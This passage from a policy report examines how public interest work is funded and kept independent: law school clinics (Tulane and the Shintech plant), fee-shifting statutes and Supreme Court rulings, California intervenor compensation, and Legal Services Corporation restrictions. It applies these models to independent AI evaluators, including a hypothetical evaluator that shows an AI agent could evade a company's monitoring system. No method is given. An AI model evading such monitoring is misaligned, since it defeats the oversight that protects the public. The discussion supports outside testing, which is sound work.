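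Clinics spread quickly. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Law School Clinics Institutionalize Political Activism* reports that 12 law schools gave credit for clinical work in 1968 and 125 out of 147 did in 1972. The time line gives a higher starting figure of 25 credit-bearing programmes, which grew to 80 in CLEPR's first two years. The two sources may be counting different things, but both show growth. By 1978 CLEPR had made 209 grants to 107 schools, worth more than $6.5 million, or about $31,000 per grant.

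CLEPR closed in 1979, but the clinics continued. Its last survey found clinical training at 80% or more of accredited law schools. CLEPR probably does not deserve all the credit, because students in the late 1960s were already eager for this kind of work. Louise Trubek cites a 1989 report that connected the spread of clinics to the political climate of the 1960s and the rise of the first public interest firms. Congress also began to fund clinics in 1978, with $1 million for the first year. Still, law schools were already paying much of the cost of their clinics when Ford's money ran out, whereas few of the foundation-funded firms had clients who covered much of theirs. The clinics now depended on universities, which have to worry about donors, trustees and legislators.

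### Tulane and the Shintech plant

In 1996 Shintech, a subsidiary of a Japanese chemical company, proposed a $700 million plastics plant in Convent, Louisiana, a community of about 3,000 people on the Mississippi River. Most residents were Black, and 40% lived below the poverty line. Eleven chemical plants already stood within a few miles. *Shintech* (Houck 2019), a history by a Tulane law professor, reports that the state offered the company more than $120 million in tax exemptions for a plant with 165 permanent jobs.

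The Tulane Environmental Law Clinic agreed to represent a group of about 100 residents who opposed the plant. It argued their case at state hearings and in state court, and petitioned the federal Environmental Protection Agency to object to the plant's air permit. In September 1997 the agency granted part of the petition. Shintech then gave up on Convent and built a smaller plant elsewhere in Louisiana.

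Governor Mike Foster had promised Shintech a "speedy, profitable" result and owned shares in its parent company. He called the students vigilantes, threatened Tulane's tax exemptions and urged its alumni to stop donating. Tulane did not restrain the clinic, so Foster and his allies turned to the Louisiana Supreme Court, which sets the rules for student practice.

The court had heard such complaints before, in 1993, when a state official whose department the clinic had sued asked Chief Justice Pascal Calogero to restrain it. He declined. But Louisiana elects its judges, and business groups had since helped to unseat two members of the court. When three business organisations complained about the clinic in 1997, Calogero was a year away from his own election. One of the organisations objected that the clinic's legal views were "in direct conflict with business positions". The organisations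 also wanted an outside body to review the clinic's cases, which Houck considers effectively a veto for industry.

The court rejected that request but investigated the state's clinics and, according to a dissenting justice, found no violations of the existing rule. In June 1998 it tightened the rule anyway, within days of an open letter from business leaders supporting Calogero's re-election. Houck thinks the timing makes the connection clear. He is hardly neutral, as a colleague of the clinic's staff, and the timing alone cannot prove a bargain. But it is hard to explain the change by anything the clinics had done wrong.

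The 1998 version allowed students to represent only people below the federal poverty line and barred them from representing local chapters of national groups such as the Sierra Club. After Calogero won, the court doubled the income limit, to $33,340 a year for a family of four, and dropped the ban on those chapters in the final rule of March 1999. Under that rule, students could represent a community organisation only if at least 51% of its members met the income limit, and they could not represent anyone whom the clinic had approached first.

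Community groups, professors and students challenged the rule in federal court, arguing that the state court had adopted it to punish the clinic for its clients' views. In *Southern Christian Leadership Conference v. Supreme Court of the State of Louisiana* (Garwood, 2001), the appeals court assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and still upheld the dismissal of their case. It reasoned that the rule did not stop anyone from speaking, since the clinic could still approach clients and its licensed lawyers could represent them. It added that students had no right to practise law and that the state court could end the privilege at any time. It also held that a neutral rule applying to every clinic in Louisiana did not violate the Constitution, even if the state justices had wanted to defuse political pressure.

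The Washington Legal Foundation's *Southern Christian Leadership Conference v. Supreme Court of Louisiana* (2001) summarises the brief it filed on the winning side. The brief argued that federal judges owe state supreme courts great deference. That principle is reasonable, but it left the clinic with little protection from its opponents, who could lawfully lobby the body that controlled its access to court.

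The rule did less damage than the clinic had feared. Babich wrote that the clinic had no shortage of clients who met the income limit. The 51% requirement was unworkable, since few people will join a group that asks for proof of their income, but the clinic found ways around it. Its licensed lawyers appeared for organisations, and students could still argue a case if an eligible member joined the suit as a named plaintiff. Babich had a reason to sound content, because his clinic still had to appear before Louisiana's judges. But Houck reached the same conclusion many years later, and the clinic was still challenging chemical plants in the same parish.

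The clinic's director, Robert Kuehn, spent nearly two years defending it and then left for another university. A clinic with fewer staff lawyers, or at a university less willing to defend it, might not have survived the dispute.

### Pressure on other clinics

Kuehn later studied similar disputes. *Lessons from Forty Years of Interference in Law School Clinics* (Kuehn and McCormack, 2011) collects examples going back to the late 1960s and groups them by whether critics tried to restrict a clinic's choice of cases and clients, its funding, or its students' right to practise. Tulane's opponents tried all three. Kuehn and McCormack found that the earliest critics mostly objected to clinics taking sides in disputes the critics saw as political.

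The following examples come from the time line and from a table that the AAUP, an association of university professors, adapted from Kuehn and McCormack's article. The time line relies partly on e-mails from clinic teachers, who remember events from their own side.

| Clinic | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 1971 | The governor objected to the clinic defending a protester who displayed the American flag on the seat of his trousers | An American Bar Association opinion said that deans should not choose a clinic's cases |
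| Tennessee, 1981–83 | The state's attorney general and the university's trustees objected to a case in which the clinic requested fees from the state | The clinic could no longer bring major cases against the state where fees were available |
| Oregon, from 1987 | After a lawsuit to protect the spotted owl, a bill threatened to close the whole law school unless it gave up the clinic | The clinic moved its lawsuits to a separate charity off campus |
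| Maryland, 2010 | Legislators tied university funding to a report on the clinic's cases and spending | They dropped the funding condition and asked for a more limited report |
| Tulane, 2010 | A bill would have taken money from universities whose clinics sued the state or sought damages | A committee rejected it after a public outcry |

Clinics often kept most of their freedom after these attacks, but the list is a poor guide to how common interference is. Kuehn and McCormack acknowledge that their examples are incomplete, though they consider them representative. Kuehn was also a plaintiff in the Louisiana case. WashU Law reports that he and Peter Joy, another law professor, have since put documents from more than 25 disputes online so that others can check the details. Even several times that many disputes would be a modest number for clinics at more than 100 schools over half a century.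 The larger worry is that clinics may quietly turn down controversial clients, which leaves no documents to collect.

The Connecticut opinion helps to explain why universities did not order their clinics to drop cases. A lawyer has a professional duty to exercise independent judgement for the client. Babich points out that administrators without a law licence cannot take over a case, and those with one would owe the client the same loyalty as the clinic's own lawyers. A university can still close a clinic or decline to renew a teacher's contract, but it would struggle to change an argument before the clinic files it.

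### Clinics for testing AI

Universities can run clinics in technical subjects too. In a cybersecurity clinic, for example, students help organisations such as charities and local governments protect their computers. A similar clinic could test AI products for people deciding whether to use them.

A school district considering an AI tutor might want to know whether it makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. Students could write several hundred questions in both languages, ask the tutor through an ordinary account and mark the answers. This would take a lot of labour but little computing power. Students could also write test tasks for better-equipped evaluators to run, as Kenyan researchers did for the government AI institutes. Students could not examine an unreleased model or find a gap in a company's internal monitoring.

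An AI clinic would also lack some of the protections that saved Tulane's. When Louisiana restricted its students, the clinic's supervisors could still go to court because they had their own licences. In an AI clinic, supervisors and students would rely on the same accounts, and a company that closed those accounts would shut out everyone at once, unless the law protected academic testers. AI testers also don't belong to a profession whose rules forbid a dean to interfere. A university could promise in writing to let the clinic's staff choose the tests and publish the results, but that promise would be easier to break than a lawyer's duty to a client.

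The stronger argument for such clinics may be the training they give students. Evaluators have few qualified people to hire, and students who had spent a term designing and marking tests would be useful recruits. Some would no doubt join AI companies instead, as some of Tulane's graduates represent polluters. Those who joined evaluators would still need experience with unreleased models and internal records, which their employers would have to provide.

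Grants that decline each year, like CLEPR's, would be a sensible way to pay for the supervisors. They would give universities time to absorb the cost and limit the influence of a donor with a conflict of interest. If an AI company paid two-thirds of a clinic's budget in the first year and nothing by the fourth, its threat to withdraw would weaken every year. The university would have to be willing to take over the salaries and to keep paying them when the clinic published something the company disliked.

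## Fee-shifting statutes and intervenor compensation

Foundations and universities pay public interest lawyers whether or not they win. Under a fee-shifting rule, the losing side pays the winner's legal costs, so lawyers who beat a polluter or a police department can collect their fees from it. The opponent then funds their work but has no say in which cases they bring or what they argue. However, the lawyers earn nothing if they lose, and the opponent will look for ways not to pay.

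### The American rule and the private attorney general

English courts have had the power to award legal fees to successful plaintiffs since 1278. In the United States, each side ordinarily pays its own lawyer, whoever wins. This "American rule" matters less when a case is about a large sum of money, because the client can promise the lawyer a share. But someone who sues to change a prison's rules or close a polluting landfill may win no money to share.

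In the 1960s federal judges began to make an exception. *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights* (Albiston and Nielsen, 2007) traces it to school desegregation cases, in which judges made school boards pay the plaintiffs' legal fees because the boards had stubbornly resisted desegregation. The plaintiffs were in effect doing the government's job, and American judges call a private party who enforces a public law in court a "private attorney general", after the government's chief lawyer. In a passage quoted by the ACLU of Virginia, the Supreme Court wrote that a civil rights plaintiff acts "not for himself alone" but also for a policy that Congress considered of the highest priority.

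The environmental groups that fought the trans-Alaska oil pipeline asked for legal fees on the basis that they had defended the rights of all citizens. A federal appeals court agreed, and added that such cases should not have to rely on lawyers' charity. It believed that a statute barred it from charging the federal government and thought charging Alaska would be inappropriate, so it ordered Alyeska, the oil companies' joint venture, to pay half of a full fee.

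In *Alyeska Pipeline Service Co. v. Wilderness Society* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–2 to reverse an order awarding legal fees to the winning side. It held that only Congress could decide which winners should recover their fees.

### Congress restores the fees

Congress responded with the Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976, which lets federal courts award a reasonable fee to the "prevailing party" in many civil rights cases. Congressional committees had heard that most victims of civil rights violations could not afford a lawyer and that private lawyers were turning such cases down.

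Under the Act, plaintiffs who win normally recover their legal fees, but defendants who win recover theirs only if the lawsuit was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless. If winning defendants normally recovered their fees too, a tenant or prisoner with a good but uncertain claim would risk having to pay a city's lawyers.

Some environmental statutes already had fee clauses in their citizen suit provisions, which let private people sue a polluter for breaking the law. Ernest Dague, who owned land beside a landfill run by the city of Burlington, Vermont, used two such provisions to sue the city. A judge ordered the city to close the landfill and pay his lawyers.

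The Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980 lets many people and organisations that win against a federal agency recover their legal fees from the government, unless the agency's position was substantially justified. The appeals court in the pipeline case had felt unable to make the government pay. In *The Role of Attorney Fee Shifting in Public Interest Litigation*, Percival and Miller counted more than 150 federal fee-shifting statutes and named the 1976 and 1980 Acts among the most important.

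Private plaintiffs now do most civil rights enforcement. In 2005, according to court statistics that Albiston and Nielsen cite, the federal government was the plaintiff in only 534 of 36,096 new civil rights cases, or 1.5%. Private enforcement gives lawyers considerable freedom, because no official has to approve a case and an agency that has grown too friendly with an industry cannot stop others from suing. But Congress decides which rights qualify for fee awards, so lawyers who rely on those awards have a reason to favour cases about those rights.

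Critics thought the lawyers had too much freedom. In 1985 a publication of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Congress had pictured clients as poor people who had suffered shocking wrongs, and had naively expected the supply of such clients to limit the number of lawsuits. It also pointed out that the right at stake in a major public interest case is often much larger than any one client's grievance. This resembles Richard Stewart's complaint that public interest lawyers appointed themselves. Fee-shifting partly answers this criticism, because the lawyers earn nothing unless they persuade a judge, a test that foundation grants don't impose.

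### What a fee award is worth

Judges usually calculate a fee by multiplying a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate, and they call the result the lodestar. In Dague's case it came to $198,027.50. The trial judge then added a bonus of 25%, or about $49,500, because the lawyers had risked earning nothing and Dague would otherwise have struggled to find suitable counsel.

In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to remove the bonus for the risk of losing. Suppose a case takes 400 hours and the reasonable rate is $300 an hour. The lodestar, which is the hours multiplied by the rate, is $120,000, but the lawyer receives it only after winning. Over many similar cases, the lawyer's average fee per case would therefore be $120,000 multiplied by the chance of winning.

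| Chance of winning | Average fee per case | Average per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays, win or lose | $120,000 | $300 |
| 80% | $96,000 | $240 |
| 50% | $60,000 | $150 |
| 20% | $24,000 | $60 |

A lawyer with enough paying clients would earn less, on average, by taking any of the cases in the last three rows. Even a case with an 80% chance of success pays a fifth less than ordinary work. To make up the difference, a court would have to divide the lodestar by the chance of winning, which would double the fee in a case with a 50% chance.

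Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, objected that this would reward bad cases. A claim with a 20% chance of success would earn five times the lodestar if it won, and one with an 80% chance would earn 1.25 times, so both would pay $120,000 on average in the example. Lawyers would no longer have a financial reason to prefer the stronger claim. He also thought the lodestar already covered part of the risk, since a difficult case takes more hours and may need a more expensive lawyer.

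Justice Harry Blackmun replied in his dissent that a court could base the bonus on how the market pays for no-win, no-fee work in general, and apply the same bonus to every case regardless of its odds. If that bonus doubled every fee, the 80% case would pay an average of $192,000 and the 20% case $48,000, so lawyers would still strongly prefer the better claim. Scalia answered that lawyers with better-than-average cases would then be overpaid. That is true, but as Blackmun warned, without a bonus lawyers have a reason to avoid even strong cases.

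In *The Role and Functioning of Public-Interest Legal Organizations*, Jolls (2004) similarly concluded that, without an adjustment for risk, fee awards in employment cases systematically pay less than ordinary hourly work. Lawyers can instead take a share of the damages, but damages often depend on wages. The lowest-paid workers are therefore the least attractive clients as well as the least able to pay by the hour.

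Nonprofit firms can accept worse odds than private lawyers. Courts generally calculate fees at market rates even for lawyers who earn a nonprofit salary, so an award can exceed what the work cost. If the 400-hour case cost a nonprofit $130 an hour, or $52,000 in total, an even chance of a $120,000 award would bring in $60,000 on average. That would cover the work but leave only $8,000 for anything else that went wrong.

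### How defendants avoid paying

A defendant can avoid paying the lawyer's fee by offering the client a good settlement on condition that the lawyer waives the fee. Because the lawyer has a duty to put the client first, a better offer is harder to refuse. In *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), Idaho offered disabled children in its care almost everything they had sued for if their lawyer waived the fee. The lawyer accepted because of that duty, then asked the courts for the fee anyway. The Supreme Court held that the 1976 Act allows such waivers.

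A defendant can also concede before the judge rules, which Albiston and Nielsen call "strategic capitulation". For years, conceding did not let defendants avoid paying fees, because nearly every federal appeals court accepted the catalyst theory, under which plaintiffs could recover fees if their lawsuit had caused the defendant to change its conduct. In its report on the 1976 Act, a committee had anticipated such concessions and written that courts should still award fees.

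The Supreme Court rejected the catalyst theory in *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia* (2001). To recover fees, plaintiffs now needed a court-approved change in their legal relationship with the defendant, such as a judgment or a settlement entered as a court order. The majority reasoned that defendants would be more willing to change their conduct if doing so did not make them liable for the plaintiff's legal fees. It dismissed the concern that good cases would go unfiled as "entirely speculative and unsupported by any empirical evidence".

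The 400-hour case shows why people were worried. Suppose the 50% chance of success consists of a 20% chance of winning a judgment and a 30% chance that the defendant gives in just before judgment. The client's prospects are unchanged, but the lawyer earns a fee only if there is a judgment. The average fee falls from $60,000 to $24,000, less than half of the nonprofit's costs.

### A survey of the damage

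Albiston and Nielsen collected the missing evidence with a survey. They used court records, directories and lists of free legal services to identify 4,588 organisations that might practise public interest law, then drew a random sample of 1,200. Of these, 270 fit their definition. Each had at least one lawyer and some involvement in litigation or similar proceedings. In 2004, 221 of the 270 completed the survey, almost all by telephone, giving a response rate of 82%, which is high for a survey of organisations.

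About 35% of the groups said *Buckhannon* had made it harder to pursue their goals, and only one said it had made it easier. Many of the others had little to lose from the ruling. A group that defends tenants against eviction, for example, represents defendants, who have not sued for anything the landlord could grant to end the case. A quarter of the groups that reported no effect received none of their budget from fees.

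The researchers then used a statistical model to find out which groups were most likely to report harm, allowing for their size and whether they took cases that could produce fees. The effects were largest in three groups:

- Organisations that also reported trouble from recent rulings on states' immunity from lawsuits had more than seven times the odds of reporting harm from *Buckhannon*. Plaintiffs usually cannot claim damages from a state, so the state can end the case by changing its policy.
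- Organisations working on civil rights, poverty or the environment had more than ten times the odds of those in other fields.
- An organisation that spent 80% of its legal effort on cases meant to change policy had nearly three times the odds of one that spent 20%.

Conservative groups were no less likely than others to report harm, although some people might have expected wealthy donors to protect them.

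These are odds ratios, which can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 20% of one set of groups reported harm, a set with seven times the odds would have a rate of about 64%, roughly three times as high. The first result is also open to bias, because the researchers identified groups that sue states by asking whether the immunity rulings had hurt them, and a director who complains about one Supreme Court decision may be inclined to complain about another.

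The open-ended answers help explain the numbers. One group said it used to resolve disputes with government lawyers early but now often held out for a court ruling, because it needed the fees to keep its staff. Others had trouble persuading outside lawyers to take cases. The result, at least for these groups, was the opposite of the early settlement the Court had predicted.

The survey results are good evidence that *Buckhannon* hurt a substantial minority of public interest groups, especially those trying to change government policy. But the survey did not measure how much money the groups lost or how many clients they turned away, and it cannot show how many lawsuits the decision prevented. Albiston and Nielsen make no claim about the size of the effect.

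The decision did not affect every statute. Courts continued to apply the catalyst theory to environmental laws that allow fees whenever a judge considers them "appropriate", and California's Supreme Court kept it for fee claims under state law. Because of small differences in statutory wording, lawyers in environmental cases had better protection than lawyers for prisoners.

### A victory that earned nothing

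In 2025 the Supreme Court closed another route to recovering legal fees. The case began when Damian Stinnie and other drivers challenged a Virginia law that automatically suspended the licences of people with unpaid court debts. Stinnie had lost his licence because he could not afford to pay a debt from traffic offences.

A judge decided that the drivers would probably win and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that protects plaintiffs until the court reaches a final decision. *Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025), a case comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes what followed. For sixteen months, they could drive without fear of punishment for having a suspended licence. Meanwhile, the head of Virginia's motor vehicle department urged legislators to repeal the law, pointing out that this would end the lawsuit and spare the department "costly legal fees". The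 legislators repealed it, and the drivers got their licences back permanently.

In *Lackey v. Stinnie*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) ruled seven to two that the drivers had not prevailed. To prevail, they needed a court to resolve their claim conclusively and grant lasting relief. They had won only a "transient victory" in court, which the legislature had made permanent. The majority said that a clear rule would save judges from long arguments about fees.

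Ten federal appeals courts had allowed fees in at least some cases like this one. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that the drivers met the requirements of the earlier decisions, because a judge had ordered the change and nobody had reversed it. At the hearing, she had given the example of a religious group that wants to march in a parade the next day. A preliminary injunction would give the group everything it wanted, and after the parade the court would have nothing left to decide.

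The case comment calls the decision a "devastating blow" to civil rights litigation, but that is a prediction, and nobody has yet repeated Albiston and Nielsen's survey for *Lackey*. A government that is about to lose can now avoid paying the other side's lawyers by repealing its policy, even after a judge has provisionally ruled against it. The incentive is the same as in 2001, and the Virginia official described it openly.

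### Experts' fees and tax limits

AI evaluators would need a fee rule that covers technical work, and American statutes differ on whether they cover it. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that an "attorney's fee" under the 1976 Act did not include expert witness fees. Congress changed this for some discrimination claims later that year, but most other suits against state and local officials still fall under the narrower rule. A prisoners' group might recover its lawyer's fees but still have to pay the doctor who examined the prison's clinic.

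The Clean Water Act and several other environmental statutes cover expert witness fees. The Equal Access to Justice Act also covers the reasonable cost of studies, engineering reports and tests that a case requires. That wording would suit AI evaluation much better, since most of the expense is in the testing.

A charitable public interest law firm also cannot fund itself entirely from fees. Under 1992 IRS guidance, fees from courts and clients together may cover no more than half the cost of its legal work, averaged over five years. A firm that spends $2 million a year on cases could therefore collect an average of at most $1 million a year in fees and would need donors for the rest.

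In practice, the limit may matter less than the difficulty of winning fees at all. Jolls reports that the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, one of the best-known civil rights firms, received $1,116,878 in fees and costs in 1998, just under 10% of its income. For years, Congress barred government-funded legal aid lawyers from claiming any fees. For an established firm, fees are probably best regarded as a supplement to grants and donations.

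### How California pays people to challenge utilities

Some regulators pay outside groups for useful work without requiring them to win a lawsuit. The best-known examples involve electricity, gas and water companies. These companies often have no competitors, so a state commission decides how much they can charge. The company submits its costs and forecasts, and other parties, called intervenors, can question its witnesses and present their own evidence.

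A company that wants to raise its prices has an advantage over its opponents because it can add the cost of its lawyers and experts to customers' bills. Customers therefore pay for the company's case even if they oppose the increase. Intervenor compensation makes money available to those who argue against it.

For *Powering Participation*, Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026) examined intervenor compensation programmes across the United States and consulted more than 64 advocates and regulators. They wrote it for Gridworks, which works on energy policy, and EDF, one of the groups that sued over the Alaska pipeline. EDF helps communities take part in utility cases, so it has an interest in generous programmes.

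California's programme covers electricity, gas, water and telecommunications. An intervenor must represent customers, show that paying its own costs would cause financial hardship, and make a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision. It can then recover reasonable costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees. The utility pays and passes the cost on to its customers.

The Utility Reform Network (TURN), for example, made a substantial contribution when Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) wanted higher limits on certain costs for 2025 and 2026. TURN challenged PG&E's forecasts, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted a growth rate of 1%, which reduced the two limits by more than $1.2 billion in total. In its claim for payment, TURN matched pages of its legal briefs with pages of the decision, and the CPUC marked each match as "Verified". The commission only had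 to decide that TURN's work had helped, not that TURN had beaten PG&E.

The CPUC has sometimes paid intervenors even when there was no final ruling on the dispute. It made awards to TURN and the Center for Accessible Technology for their work on a telecommunications merger that it stopped reviewing for unrelated reasons. Companies affiliated with AT&T challenged the awards in court, arguing, according to *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*, that nobody can contribute substantially to a decision on a case that has become moot. Virginia's drivers lost their fees because of a similar argument.

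The programme can support a permanent organisation. According to Sforza, a reporter for the *Orange County Register*, TURN received $24.8 million of the $26.4 million it asked for between 2020 and early 2024, or roughly $6 million a year. TURN has 12 lawyers and five policy analysts, who work on about 100 proceedings in a typical year. By its own calculation, it saved Californians hundreds of millions of dollars over the period.

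### Delay and dependence

Intervenors get paid after they do the work, often long after. The Protect Our Communities Foundation filed a claim for $596,586.50 in December 2024. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), a list dated May 2026, shows that the commissioners were due to consider the claim that month, almost 17 months later.

Others waited longer. The CPUC's list for August 2026 includes five claims from one small organisation, the Green Power Institute, that were worth almost $770,000 together and had been with the staff for about 18 months or more. A large group can borrow or use its reserves while it waits, but a neighbourhood association may be unable to pay an expert witness at all. Westbrook and colleagues found that this keeps many community groups and Native American tribes out of utility cases, and that several states are moving towards paying some or all of the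 money in advance.

Delay may also help explain why a few organisations receive so much of the money. TURN is by far the largest recipient in the utility programme. In a separate California programme for insurance prices, Consumer Watchdog received about $1.43 million in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026). The only other recipient got $47,500. Insurance Business' *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows* reports that an insurers' association accused Consumer Watchdog of abusing the process and causing delays. Insurers would benefit from weaker opposition, but the state's insurance commissioner has also proposed changes to bring in more groups.

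Concentration has some advantages, because an experienced intervenor knows where a company is likely to exaggerate its costs. But it makes the public's side depend on one organisation's judgement about which cases matter. It also makes that organisation depend on the regulator, because the CPUC decides whether TURN's work was useful and adjusts the hourly rates every year. This gives TURN a financial reason to avoid antagonising the commission, though it is free to attack PG&E. TURN's high success rate could mean that its claims are reasonable, that its relationship with the commission is comfortable, or both.

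### What an AI version would need

A fee rule is of little use to an evaluator who has no right to start or join a case. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. As enacted, it lets only the state attorney general sue for civil penalties when a company breaks these rules. Employees who face retaliation for reporting dangers can sue and ask for lawyers' fees. An outside evaluator who found that a company was ignoring its plan could tell the attorney general, but could not sue the company under the penalty provision or charge it for the evaluation.

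Legislators could add a citizen-suit provision, like those in environmental law. This would work best for duties that a judge can check, such as a duty to run the tests a company has promised. It would be harder to use for a vague duty to keep risk acceptably low, because the judge would have to decide a technical dispute that experts have not settled. A legal requirement to hire an auditor would give judges something definite to enforce, but would not by itself let outsiders sue.

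Utility-style hearings may be a better fit. Suppose a state commission reviewed AI companies' safety plans, and Larch, the hypothetical evaluator with eight staff, intervened in the review of one company. Larch spends 600 hours and $80,000 of computing power testing the company's monitoring system, and shows that an AI agent could evade it. The commission orders the company to fix the system and to pay Larch. At $250 an hour plus the computing, Larch would receive $230,000. Under a rule that covered only lawyers, it would receive nothing.

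The company would pay but would not choose Larch, set its fee or approve its findings. It also could not save money by withdrawing without the commission's approval. The commission would need the power to make the company provide its model and records, because payment alone would leave Larch testing the public version. The commission, rather than the company, would decide which dangerous details to keep confidential.

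The choice between "prevailing" and "contributing" would matter even more for evaluators than for lawyers. If Larch earned a fee only when it proved a company wrong, it would have a reason to exaggerate dangers and would earn nothing for careful work showing that a model was safe. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed conditions for embedded evaluators rule out payments that depend on the findings for much the same reason. Minnesota's utility programme has a test that would avoid this problem, because it pays for participation that the commission found useful and seriously considered, which could include evidence that a company's plan is sound.

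Larch would still have to cover $230,000 in costs until it was paid. If that took a year and a half, as it did for the Green Power Institute, Larch might have to turn down the next case because it has only eight staff. Paying for computing in advance and the rest after the commission's decision would reduce that risk without guaranteeing payment for poor work.

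## The Legal Services Corporation and the conditions on government money

A legal aid office, which gives free help to people too poor to hire a lawyer, can't fund itself from fee awards. Most disputes over evictions, debts and benefits never produce one, and the office has to pay its staff while it waits for those that do. The US government has funded many of these offices in advance since 1965, for most of that time through the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), a nonprofit that Congress created. This funding pays for far more lawyers than Ford's grants did, but it comes with conditions, some of which restrict what an office may do with donations from other sources.

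### Lawyers who sued the government

Charities and bar associations had run small legal aid offices since the early twentieth century. In 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, began giving local groups federal grants to hire lawyers. The American Bar Association supported the programme. According to *The Future of Public Interest Law* (Cummings, 2011), many local bar associations opposed it as a threat to their members' business. The programme still grew quickly, and by 1972 it had 2,660 lawyers in roughly 850 offices.

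Most of these lawyers worked mainly on evictions, debts and divorces. But when the same rule kept causing problems for clients, it made sense to challenge the rule, and often it was a government rule. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), legal services lawyers in New York persuaded the Supreme Court that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. California Rural Legal Assistance (CRLA), a federally funded group, sued over Governor Ronald Reagan's cuts to the state's health insurance for poor people and won in the state supreme court in 1967.

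Politicians who lost such cases objected to taxpayers funding the lawsuits. Senator George Murphy of California proposed barring federally funded lawyers from suing government agencies, but the Senate rejected the proposal. In December 1970 Reagan vetoed CRLA's federal grant, as governors could then do, and his officials accused the group of many abuses. Three judges from other states investigated and found the accusations baseless, and CRLA kept its funding.

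Federal officials had been able to protect CRLA by overruling a governor, but nobody could have protected it from them. The programme's supporters therefore wanted to take the programme out of the president's control. Richard Nixon accepted the idea of a separate corporation, but in 1971 he vetoed a bill to create one, partly because it limited his choice of directors. He signed the Legal Services Corporation Act in July 1974, two weeks before he resigned.

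### A corporation between politicians and lawyers

Under the Act, Congress gives money to LSC, which passes it on to independent local nonprofits. The president appoints LSC's 11 directors with the Senate's approval, and no more than six may belong to the same party. Each local group hires its own lawyers and chooses its own cases, within the rules. Its clients can normally earn no more than 125% of the federal poverty line, or $41,250 for a family of four in 2026.

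At least a third of each local group's board must also be people who qualify for help. This gives LSC's grantees a better answer than Ford's firms had to the complaint that public interest lawyers appoint themselves.

The corporation gave the lawyers only partial protection. The Act barred them from most cases about abortion, school desegregation and the military draft, and Congress still set LSC's budget every year. Reagan tried to close LSC after he became president in 1981. Congress refused, but it cut the budget from $321 million to $241 million, and Reagan appointed several directors who were hostile to the programme.

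### The 1996 conditions

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994, and some of their leaders wanted to phase LSC out. In a 1996 compromise, Congress kept LSC but cut its funding to $278 million, from $400 million the year before, and imposed new conditions on every group that took its money. Supporters of the conditions argued that taxpayers should help poor people with their own legal problems but not fund lawyers' political causes.

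Congress banned LSC-funded lawyers from bringing class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Suppose a landlord charges 300 tenants an illegal fee of $200 each. A class action could recover the whole $60,000. If ten of the tenants go to an LSC-funded lawyer, the lawyer can sue only for those ten, so the landlord repays $2,000 and keeps $58,000.

The lawyer also can't ask the city council for a clearer ban on the fee, because LSC-funded groups may not lobby legislators or try to influence an agency's rules. There are narrow exceptions, such as using other funds to answer an official's written request.

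Another condition stopped the groups from claiming legal fees from the losing side. This cost them income and weakened their bargaining position. A landlord who can lose only $200 might fight the case, but he is more likely to settle if he might also have to pay $6,000 for the tenant's lawyer. Congress lifted the ban on claiming fees at the end of 2009, but the bans on class actions and lobbying remain.

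Further restrictions excluded particular clients, including prisoners, certain categories of immigrants and people facing drug-related eviction from public housing (Nielsen and Albiston, 2006, *The Organization of Public Interest Practice*). Congress also forbade the lawyers to challenge its new welfare laws.

These conditions covered nearly everything a group did, whoever paid for it, so in practice Congress could control an office's whole programme by supplying part of its budget. If an office received $1 million from LSC and $1 million from private donors, it could not spend the donors' million on a class action. The donors would have to give to a different organisation. After legal aid groups sued over this rule, LSC issued new regulations in 1997 that let a grantee work with an unrestricted partner, but the two had to be legally, physically and financially separate. In a rural area that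 struggles to support one legal aid office, donors are unlikely to pay for a second office and staff.

### What the Supreme Court struck down

A group of New York legal aid lawyers, clients and donors challenged the conditions in court. The Supreme Court considered only one of them, in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001). That condition let LSC-funded lawyers help a client claim welfare benefits as long as they did not argue that the welfare law itself was invalid.

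If an official cut off a mother's benefits after misreading her income, her lawyer could point out the mistake. But if the official had correctly applied an unconstitutional rule, the lawyer could not challenge the rule in court and might have to drop the case.

The justices struck down this condition five to four. In 1991 the Court had let the government forbid federally funded family planning clinics to advise patients about abortion, reasoning that the government may choose the message it pays for. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a legal aid lawyer is different because she speaks for her client, often against the government. He added that judges need to hear every serious argument, and that a client poor enough to qualify for legal aid would probably not find another lawyer to make it.

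Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that Congress had only declined to pay for certain lawsuits and had silenced nobody. People who wanted to bring those lawsuits, he said, were no worse off than if LSC had never existed. That fairly describes clients who would otherwise have had no lawyer, but it is less convincing for donors, because the 1996 rules restricted their money too.

The decision had a narrow effect. Lawyers could now argue that a welfare law was invalid when an individual client's claim depended on that argument, and a successful appeal could change the law for others. But they still could not make the argument in a class action, and the restriction on private money stayed in force.

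### Large restricted groups and small free ones

Nielsen and Albiston's 2004 survey of 221 organisations, which also asked about the *Buckhannon* decision, is the best source on how government money had changed the field. They compared the answers with those from the 1975 survey of public interest law firms.

| | 1975 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of lawyers | 7 | 13 |
| Average number of other staff | 5 | 40 |
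| Groups with budgets above $1.4 million, in 2004 dollars | 26% | 42% |
| Income from foundations | 42% | 21% |
| Income from state and local government | 1% | 28% |
| Income from federal government | 8% | 21% |

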